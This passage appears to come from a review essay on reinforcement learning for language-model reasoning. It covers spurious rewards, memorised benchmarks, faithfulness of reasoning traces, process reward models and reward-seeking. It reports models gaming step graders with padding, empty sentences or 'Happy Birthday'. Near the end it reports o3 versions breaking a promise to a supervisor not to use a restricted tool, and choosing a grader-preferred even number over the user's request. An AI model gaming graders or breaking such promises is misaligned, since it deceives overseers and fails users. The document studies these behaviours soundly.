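If rewards are random, the pushes towards and away from any habit should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues think GRPO's cap on how far a token's probability can move in one round prevented this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a cap of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. If it drifts past either limit, the formula ignores pushes that would take it further out but still applies pushes back towards the old value, so the two sides balance. A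 token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach. Only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen already often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to more than 90%. They argue that the training made a useful practice more common without teaching the model which answers were right.

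Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly remembered the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", completed the question about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power and gave the correct answer, 7. On a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions from their first 60%.

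They then generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any model's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the results until they passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. However, the correct reward gave more information than a pass or fail, because it rose as the model's answer got closer to the right number.

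Memory may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. Gupta and Joshi count a model's existing strength as a third explanation, because some models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and caps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the string came with a maths instruction, so the prompt alone can bring out abilities that random updates then reinforce.

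Whichever explanation is right, comparing a model before and after training doesn't show that the reward caused all of the improvement. Part of the gain may come from memory or from learning to put answers in the expected format. A copy trained on random rewards is a much better comparison.

### Whether a model uses the steps it writes

A reasoning trace may be sound and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduced two ways to measure this.

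*Causal importance* measures how much a model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the whole trace:

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose two models write the same four-line solution to the Bolton problem and both answer 20. Each line counts as one token here to keep the sums short.

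| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that model A answers 20 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Chance that model B answers 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Model A needs the trace, while model B would have given the same answer after one line.

*Sufficiency* measures whether somebody could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. "Find how many like each subject, then add the two groups" would score 0, because the model would need the numbers in the question. "Ten like maths and 10 like history, so add them" would score 1. The lucky solution to the Bolton problem would probably score 1 too, since sufficiency doesn't require the steps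 to be true.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the puzzles, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki came to write nothing in its trace except "reasoning process here", a phrase it had copied from the instructions.

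The researchers also trained models to answer without writing a trace. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the models that wrote traces, so the traces were not improving the answers there. On the other puzzles, the models that wrote traces scored 18 points higher.

A model that doesn't use its trace may still have the concept. In one of the puzzles, the model must work out what a grid of numbers looks like after several changes, such as a rotation. A model that can do this internally for any grid has the concept in the sense used here, even if its trace is uninformative. Yu and colleagues' results are better evidence that answer rewards can make traces uninformative than that they make learning shallow.

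The effect also varies with the task and the model. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally improved on the puzzles as well, but causal importance stayed near zero on some of them.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a few traces from a stronger model before rewarding it for correct answers. They tried this on eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero.

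| Example traces | Causal importance after rewards | Sufficiency after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The examples demonstrated a method but did not include final answers, so they may have taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to explain them.

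The other remedy was to add one of the two scores to the reward for the answer. Raising either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have increased its sufficiency by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. Causal importance has a similar weakness as a reward, because a trace scores higher if it leaves the answer uncertain until the last line. If model A's chance of answering 20 had stayed at 10% after the third line, its score would have risen from 0.30 to 0.40 without any better reasoning.

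### The same problem in another story

Transfer tests measure more directly whether a model has learned the concept. Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic expressions rule out memorised answers, but they are of the same kind as the training problems, so they don't test transfer. Minerva's problems differ more from the training problems, and Wen and colleagues' model made no progress on them. But many of them also require physics, so a model that understands the mathematics may still fail them because it doesn't know the physics.

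Zhang and colleagues' stories allow a cleaner test. The question "The city has 3 high schools and twice as many primary schools. How many schools is that?" needs the same calculation as the question about lions and elephants. The researchers varied how many school stories the model saw before and during training with rewards, and its other training stories were about zoos.

| School stories before the rewards | School stories during the rewards | Result on school stories |
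|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, with two operations | 50% | Little or no success |
| 1%, with two operations | 50% | Strong results, even with 20 operations |
| 1%, with two operations | 0–1% | Little transfer from zoo stories |
| 1%, with two operations | 10% | Gain of more than 76 points in 128 attempts |
| 0.1%, with up to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer from zoo stories |

The last row is the best evidence here that answer rewards can improve something more general than a routine for one type of story. The model earned rewards only for zoo problems, but it also got better at school problems. However, it had already seen a very small number of long school stories. When it had seen only short school stories, practice on zoo problems did little to improve its performance on school problems, even though the arithmetic was the same.

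So the same reward produced transfer from one starting model and hardly any from another. This counts against both the claim that answer rewards generally teach shortcuts and the claim that a reliable checker and plenty of attempts are enough to teach the concept. The models' solutions to the harder school stories also became less like the zoo solutions in structure, so the models were not just copying zoo solutions with the nouns changed. However, these models are very small, and a large model that has read about both zoos and schools may connect them much more easily.

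### Inside the network

A model can pass a transfer test by using a shortcut that the testers didn't think of. Looking at the computation inside the network could reveal the shortcut. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way after it was trained with uninformative rewards.

The first measure was *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. It was getting better at producing those answers and worse at predicting the text around them. Llama and OLMo did not show this split, and neither did Qwen on problems that had probably not leaked into its training data.

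Yan and colleagues looked for where this happened by copying activity from the trained network into the original one, layer by layer, and counting how many of the new correct answers the original network then gave. Copying from layers 18 to 20 restored many of them, but the effect dropped sharply from layer 21 onwards. The researchers think the network retrieves a memorised answer in the earlier layers and adapts its processing to that answer in the later ones. They could raise or lower performance on the leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular signals in these layers.

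This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the network changed its answers. But the researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include a few questions it had learned to solve. More importantly, they contrasted recalling an answer with working it out, and a shortcut is different from both. A model that subtracts whenever it sees "left" does calculate, and it can do so on problems it has never seen. The study also provides little evidence about correct rewards, since the training used rewards unrelated to good reasoning.

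### Training identical copies

The benchmark scores of leading models can't settle the question, because developers don't publish versions of a model that differ only in what was rewarded. For a fair test, researchers would start with a model whose earlier training data they had chosen themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did. The problems could be stories like the ones about Ann's marbles, but long enough to have several steps to mark. Subtracting whenever the word "left" appears would always be part of a correct solution in one set of training problems, and would fail half the time in the other. Researchers would train separate copies of the model on each set, rewarding one copy for right answers, one for solutions in which every step is right, and one at random. All the copies would get the same number of attempts at problems that the starting model sometimes solves.

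The transfer test would use new stories in which the word "left" appears but subtracting is wrong. The copies given random rewards would show how much improvement comes from the training procedure alone. If copies rewarded for answers failed the test even after training on the varied problems, while copies rewarded for steps passed, that would strongly support the view that answer rewards teach shortcuts. If both kinds of copy passed after the varied problems and failed after the uniform ones, the choice of problems would matter more than whether answers or steps were rewarded. The second result is quite possible, because on the uniform problems subtracting is a correct step and also gives the right answer.

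Researchers could then look inside the copies that passed. If a copy keeps track of how many marbles Ann had at the start, changing that number inside the network should change the final answer by the right amount. If the answer doesn't change that way, the copy may be using another shortcut that the new stories didn't expose.

With 1,000 test problems, each copy's score would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Two training runs with the same reward can differ by more than that, so researchers would need several runs for each of the six combinations. Five runs of each, or 30 in total, would be affordable for a model with 100 million parameters but very expensive for a leading model. A leading model's much broader earlier training could also change the result.

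## Does rewarding a model's steps teach it to reason or to look as if it does?

Outside invented problems like the stories about zoos and schools, developers usually have to rely on people, other models or statistical estimates to score a model's steps, and all of these make mistakes. A model trained on those scores may learn to reason better, or it may only learn to write steps that score well.

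### What a step score measures

Markers can also disagree about what makes a step good. In the third line of the lucky solution to the Bolton problem, a subtraction error happens to give the right number for history. Five ways of scoring steps would probably treat that line like this:

| Method | What a high score means | Score for the third line |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | A person accepts the line | Low |
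| Completions | A model usually reaches the right answer from here | High |
| Reference solution | The line contains an expected number | High |
| Model as judge | Another model finds no fault | Low, if it notices the mistake |
| Rubric | The solution meets a written standard | 0 for the whole solution |

Developers normally use human labels indirectly, by training a process reward model on them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

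The method based on completions needs an answer key but no human markers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model finish a solution eight times from a given line and used the share of right answers as the line's score. In the Bolton problem, the false second line says that 15 students like science. Most completions from that line would leave nobody for history and answer 10, so the estimate would be low. It would rise again after the false third line, because only one easy addition remains. The estimate measures the chance of reaching the right answer, and a second mistake can improve that chance. It is also noisy. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

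A judge model needs only instructions. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the judge the question, the right answer and the solution to be judged, and tell it to assume the working is correct unless it finds a fundamental error. The instructions can also include a rubric that grades faults by how serious they are. In Shao and colleagues' rubric for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error scores 0.

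### Right answers that also need sound working

Wang and colleagues gave an attempt a reward of 1 only if its answer was right and the judge accepted its working. With a perfect judge, the sound solution to the Bolton problem would earn 1 and the other three attempts 0, giving the sound solution an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. This fixes a fault in each of the simpler rewards. The answer check encouraged the lucky solution, and the share of correct lines encouraged an attempt that answered 30.

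They trained two Qwen models this way and two more with the same judge checking only the answers. The table gives the average over seven tests and three of the individual results.

| Test | 8 billion parameters: answers only | Answers and working | 14 billion parameters: answers only | Answers and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
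| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.2% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |

The smaller model improved on all seven tests. The larger one improved on six but lost almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, the broadest of them. All seven tests score only final answers, so they don't measure whether the models' reasoning steps also became sounder.

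Wang and colleagues had 18 experts label 2,530 solutions to university-level maths and science problems. When one of these solutions reached the right answer through flawed working, the judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, detected the flaw only 46% of the time. If it caught the lucky Bolton solution that often and never rejected the sound one, the lucky solution's average advantage would fall from +1 under an answer check to about +0.28. So a judge like this can weaken the reward for lucky answers without reversing it. It probably does better on ordinary solutions, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which its verdict varied across eight readings.

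They also trained models with five judges. The more accurate a judge was on the labelled solutions, the better the model it trained, and a straight line accounted for more than 92% of the variation at each size. But the judges that were better at checking steps were mostly better at checking answers too, so the pattern doesn't show which skill mattered.

### A grader for the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a model to grade proofs. This grader could earn its reward even when it invented criticisms, much as a model rewarded for correct answers can earn its reward with unsound reasoning. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the grader's reward by a second grader's rating of the criticisms. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the second grader also produced those two quality figures, so part of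 the rise could reflect what it tends to rate highly rather than better criticism.

The second grader had itself learned by matching experts' scores, and its reward did not depend on its reasoning. Each new grader can check the reasoning of the one before, but the last one is still trained on results.

Shao and colleagues also made the model that writes proofs assess its own work, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. If the answer is in the right format, the reward is

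$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times (1 - |\text{own estimate} - \text{proof score}|) \times \text{quality of self-criticism}$$

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets a reward of 0. If it instead scores the proof 0 and correctly explains what is wrong, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model is therefore rewarded for reporting that its proof failed, but rewarded much more for fixing the proof first.

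In the last two rounds of training, graders replaced the human markers. Several copies of the grader assessed each new proof, other copies checked their criticisms, and the proof received the lowest score that enough of the checked assessments supported. Human experts later confirmed the competition results, which is good evidence that the finished system can write valid proofs. The results are weaker evidence that rewarding steps helped, because Shao and colleagues compared the system with other companies' models, which differ from it in much more than the reward.

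### Better answers with worse working

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* describes a small experiment that separates the quality of a model's answers from the quality of its working. The model had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K's word problems. The step reward compared the numbers in each step with those in a reference solution, and a penalty discouraged solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

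| Reward | Right answers | Well-formed traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | Not reported |

The model rewarded only for steps got the most answers right, but its traces were longer and more often contradicted themselves. Its training was supposed to raise the share of steps that matched the reference, yet that share was 64%, compared with 77% for the model rewarded for answers. The abstract's claim that step rewards improved the traces as well as the answers therefore doesn't hold for this model.

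The gap between 10 and 18 well-formed traces could be due to chance, and each reward had only one training run. The last step of a reference solution also normally contains the answer, so the step reward included much of an answer check. The experiment gives some evidence that step rewards help a weak model find right answers, but no evidence that they automatically make its working sounder. Giving the answer a small weight in the reward may help with that.

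### How a wrong solution can outscore a sound one

Each step of a solution gets a score, and training needs to combine these scores. Suppose a marker gives a good line 0.9 and a false line 0.1. The table compares a sound four-line solution with three attempts that don't solve the problem. One of these attempts adds six harmless lines, such as "Let us review what we know so far."

| Attempt | Sum of scores | Average | Lowest |
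|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, four lines | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four lines, one of them false | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| The same, with six harmless lines added | **8.2** | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| One empty sentence, scored 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.00** | **1.0** |

Adding up the step scores rewards padding so much that the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the sound one. Potential-based rewards avoid this because their extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt. Taking the average score reduces the gain from padding, and taking the lowest score removes it. But under both rules, the highest-scoring attempt is a sentence that avoids mistakes by not claiming anything.

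Models have found all of these tricks in training. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded a model with the sum of its step scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates. Their grader rated lines of planning highly, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problem. After 80 updates it averaged about 30% on five maths tests, compared with 39.5% before training. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models also pad their answers when the step scores are averaged. They split simple operations into needless smaller steps, which raised the share of correct steps.

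Cheng and colleagues did much better when they judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step. At its best point in training, their 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% with answer rewards, and it learned about three times as fast. But after about 270 updates, it learned to produce irrelevant or empty responses, including "Happy Birthday", because the grader gave them high marks.

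Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one test with only 40 problems. Without that test, the averages are 45.3% for answer rewards, 45.4% for step rewards and 46.0% for the mixture of the two. With the two other models trained, however, the mixture beat answer rewards by more than 3 points even without that test. Adding a few answer checks therefore seems to make step rewards safer and more useful.

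In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with no answer checks. They used as the reward the lowest score from one of their graders, which looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 updates, the model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect reward without answering any problem correctly.

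Their other grader estimates the chance of success, so an empty opening earned less from it. The model instead learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
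| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% came from the content, but that content wasn't necessarily correct, since the model never got more than about 4% of its training problems right. This is close to a worst case, because the problems were so hard for such a small model that it had few sound solutions to build on, while writing in a style the grader rewarded was easy.

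### Keeping the answer check in charge

Ye and colleagues wanted to use the information in step scores without giving the solver an incentive to maximize them. A process reward model learns from a fixed collection of solutions, but the solver's writing changes during training. The solver soon writes solutions unlike any in that collection, especially on hard problems, and these are the ones the process reward model is most likely to misjudge. If its score is part of the reward, training pushes the solver toward solutions that the process reward model mistakenly scores too high.

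Their method, PROF, therefore uses the scores only to decide which attempts to learn from. Suppose five of eight attempts have the right answer and PROF keeps four. It picks the two right attempts with the highest average step scores and two of the three wrong ones, chosen at random or for their low scores. The model then learns from those four with an ordinary answer reward, so a wrong solution can't earn a positive advantage, however good its steps look.

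| Starting model | Answers only | Step scores added to the reward | Step scores as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

When Ye and colleagues added the step scores to the reward, all three models did worse than with answers alone, and the Qwen models' solutions became long and repetitive. The last column gives the better of the two versions of the filter. With Llama, the other version scored 22.7%, slightly below answers alone. Filtering takes more computing because the model writes attempts that it never learns from, but filtering kept its advantage when Ye and colleagues compared runs that used the same amount of computing.

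The filter is fairly weak. Claude judged that about 26% of a sample of right answers from the larger Qwen model before training had flawed working. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of these, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, 6% of the filtered model's right answers had flawed working, compared with 8% for the model trained on answers alone. The samples differ, but this suggests that answer rewards alone removed most of the flawed working.

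*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores to address a different problem, which is that GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time. The method uses ordinary answer rewards when some attempts succeed and others fail, and step scores only when all of them fail. Lucky answers therefore still receive full reward.

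A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with answer rewards averaged 24.8% on six maths tests, and VeriGate raised this to 27.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these figures average the relative improvement on each test, which looks large when a score starts near zero.

The restriction on when to use step scores seems to matter more than how the method combines them. The smaller model averaged 10.0% when its only reward was the product of its step scores, but 26.7% when the method used that product only for questions where every attempt had failed.

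VeriGate's formula scores each line by adding up the step scores from that line to the end. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the model gains nothing if the grader raises all these totals for a question by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover padding, where extra lines raise the totals of one attempt but not another. Suppose two failed attempts have four and ten lines, all scored 0.9. The average total is about 4.2, and the highest in the short attempt is 3.6, so training pushes the model away from every line of the short attempt and toward the first six lines of the long one. Using step scores only when all attempts fail limits the damage, because once any attempt succeeds, the reward comes from the answer check instead.

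Scoring a trained model with a different grader can show how much the model has adapted to the one used in training. The model rewarded with the product of its step scores scored 0.508 with its training grader but only 0.033 with another. The VeriGate model scored 0.201 and 0.142, respectively. Both models got about 2% of these problems right. The first model had mostly learned what its own grader scored highly, while the second had learned something that raised its scores with both graders. That had not yet improved the second model's answers.

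Some developers reward good steps only if the model succeeds at the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists one such method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards reasoning only if the program works. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) similarly recommends making the credit for an agent's actions depend on whether it completes the task.

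Another option is to phase out the step reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned a fixed bonus for good steps, such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the bonus to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The average score was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, but the agent kept more of the habits the bonus had encouraged.

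### Technification in students and models

These failures resemble technification, as when Marton's students answered a deep reader's questions without following the argument. The students knew which questions were coming, and a fixed process reward model is just as predictable because it applies the same standard to every attempt. Both the students and the model being trained are judged only on their text, which can look right without understanding. Penalising unwanted thoughts in a trace can likewise hide them without removing the behaviour.

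But students have some idea of what an acceptable answer looks like, and most stop once they have written one. Training keeps changing a model as long as its score can rise, even if its output stops looking like reasoning. No teacher would accept "Happy Birthday" as a solution, so a model that writes it has found a fault in the grader rather than learned to imitate understanding. The elaborate wrong solutions that Tiwari and colleagues found are much closer to technification.

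Marton's students produced the summaries he asked for but remembered less of the chapter. The opposite happened with the 0.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for steps, which got more answers right while its working got worse.

Developers also have remedies that teachers lack. They can score old traces with a new grader, or return to an earlier copy of the model and train it again with a different reward. A teacher who finds that a class has learned to fake its working can change the questions, but can't undo the term's teaching and start again.

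### When step rewards improved more than appearances

The clearest case is still the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which models did better on long stories when training also rewarded their steps. A program checked those steps exactly, so persuasive wording couldn't raise the score.

The evidence is only partial when the graders are less reliable. The smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained did better in both science and mathematics, but they tested only its answers. Ye and colleagues found that both answers and working improved, but only in mathematics, and the working improved only slightly. In both experiments, a wrong answer could not earn a positive reward. With learned graders and no answer checks, Cheng and colleagues found only temporary gains, and Tiwari and colleagues found almost none.

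Step rewards seem to improve more than how a model's reasoning looks when a wrong answer can't earn a high reward and the step grader is either exact or has limited influence. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different models and problems, and most didn't test transfer to problems where only incidental features had changed.

An experiment could vary the marker and keep everything else the same. Researchers would train copies of one small model on computer-generated stories, where a program can check the steps exactly, with four different rewards:

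| Copy | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| A | A right answer |
| B | A right answer, with every step correct according to the program |
| C | A right answer, with working that a learned grader accepts |
| D | The same as C, but with a grader drawn at random from several in each round |

Afterwards, C's grader and the program would both mark the working of all four copies on familiar stories. The copies would then take a transfer test with stories whose wording suggests the wrong operation.

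If C's grader scored C's working higher than A's but the program rated it no sounder, C would have learned only to look as if it reasons. If B's working was sounder than A's but B did no better on the transfer test, B would have learned to write good working for one kind of story. If B did better on both, rewarding steps would have taught it more of the concept. Copy D tests whether predictability is part of the problem, as technification suggests. If it is, D's working should be sounder than C's, provided the graders are equally accurate on average and make different mistakes.

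Researchers could check whether a model uses the reasoning it writes by changing a number halfway through, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

Each reward would need several training runs. If runs with the same reward typically differ by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points takes about

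$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{3^2} \approx 7$$

runs per reward, or 28 altogether. Researchers could repeat the comparison on real mathematics with proofs in Lean, whose kernel would take the place of the program.

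## Does a model have motives that a reward can displace?

When a promised prize or pressuring praise reduces a child's interest in a task, psychologists usually explain it by how the child interprets the reward. She may conclude that she is only doing the task for the prize, or that the adult is trying to control her. For a model to lose interest in the same way, it would already need some inclination towards the task, and it would have to interpret the reward as well as have its network changed by it.

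### Reward as an update

In most reinforcement learning, the model never sees its reward. After attempt $i$, training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attempt } i \mid \text{question})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. The reward enters only through the advantage $A_i$, which sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. The model's input is the question and its own text, which don't include the checker's 1 or 0, whereas a child who has been promised a certificate knows about it before she starts.

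In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever the robot's network has just been doing. It has probably been recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so those habits grow stronger. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself, because none of its past rewards strengthened plans about buttons.

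Turner argues that selecting models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that aim at reward, just as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms that aim at passing on their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around, training can't favour robots that aim at reward over robots that aim at red objects. The same ambiguity arose between shape and location for the network that sorted stars from moons.

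Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He thinks an agent could seek reward in this way, but that reward is unlikely to be its main aim. He also concedes two points relevant to language models. He had not yet worked out how earlier training on text would change the starting point, and training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward. Those thoughts could help with both mazes and sonnets, while only training on mazes strengthens a skill specific to mazes.

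Others reject the general argument. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer Gwern with the view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms produce agents that aim at reward. Reward's roles as a learning signal and as a goal are also hard to separate in people. In a talk on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agency, de Font Reaulx sets out two opposing demands on whatever acts as reward in us: it should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, but also something of basic value that a person tries to achieve.

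### Models that have read about graders

Turner's robot starts out with no concept of reward. A language model's pretraining text includes discussions of reinforcement learning, benchmarks and graders, so before it receives its first reward it can already write a line such as "the tests probably include an empty list".

Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a programming task. In four of them it considers what the tests are likely to check, and three of those pass. Of the other 12, five pass. Half of all the attempts succeed, compared with three quarters of those that considered the tests, so the total push on considering the tests is

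$$\frac{4\,(0.75 - 0.5)}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}} = +2$$

Training makes a model think about the tests more often, although no developer decided to reward this. It can happen even if the model doesn't care about reward, but only if the tests are imperfect, or at least easier to think about than the task itself.

Developers have found this kind of thinking in their models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to game, and that the difference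 grew during training. When they pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the network was using this information and not just storing it.

A model can know about a grader without having a motive to please it. A model that writes "to score well, I should check the edge cases" may only mean that it should do the job properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives a stranger example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. That answer is harder to explain as an attempt to serve the user, but the researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

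### Telling a motive from a learned association

A model may game a test because training has linked that response to that kind of prompt, or because it expects the grader to reward it. The two look identical as long as the grader keeps rewarding the same thing. To separate them, researchers can change what the model believes about the grader without changing the task. The behaviour should change if it depends on an expected reward, and continue if it is only an association with the task.

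Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, did this by training models on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users preferred another. A second copy of the model read documents in which the preferences were the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy writes the loop in the first style, the *grader gap* is

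$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, the grader doesn't})$$

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero, and a model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The documents had to mention both parties because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might therefore have been trying to please users.

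The researchers used the documents as training data because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. They turned each description of a party's preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied that behaviour.

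To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version had its largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. So the method can detect which party a model follows, at least when training has made the preference strong.

A later test had more at stake. A model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

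| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's style preferences more than the early ones did, while their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. This is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to beliefs about the grader in particular.

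All these versions came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so they may differ a lot from the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also can't rule out unnoticed differences between the documents about the grader and those about other parties. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

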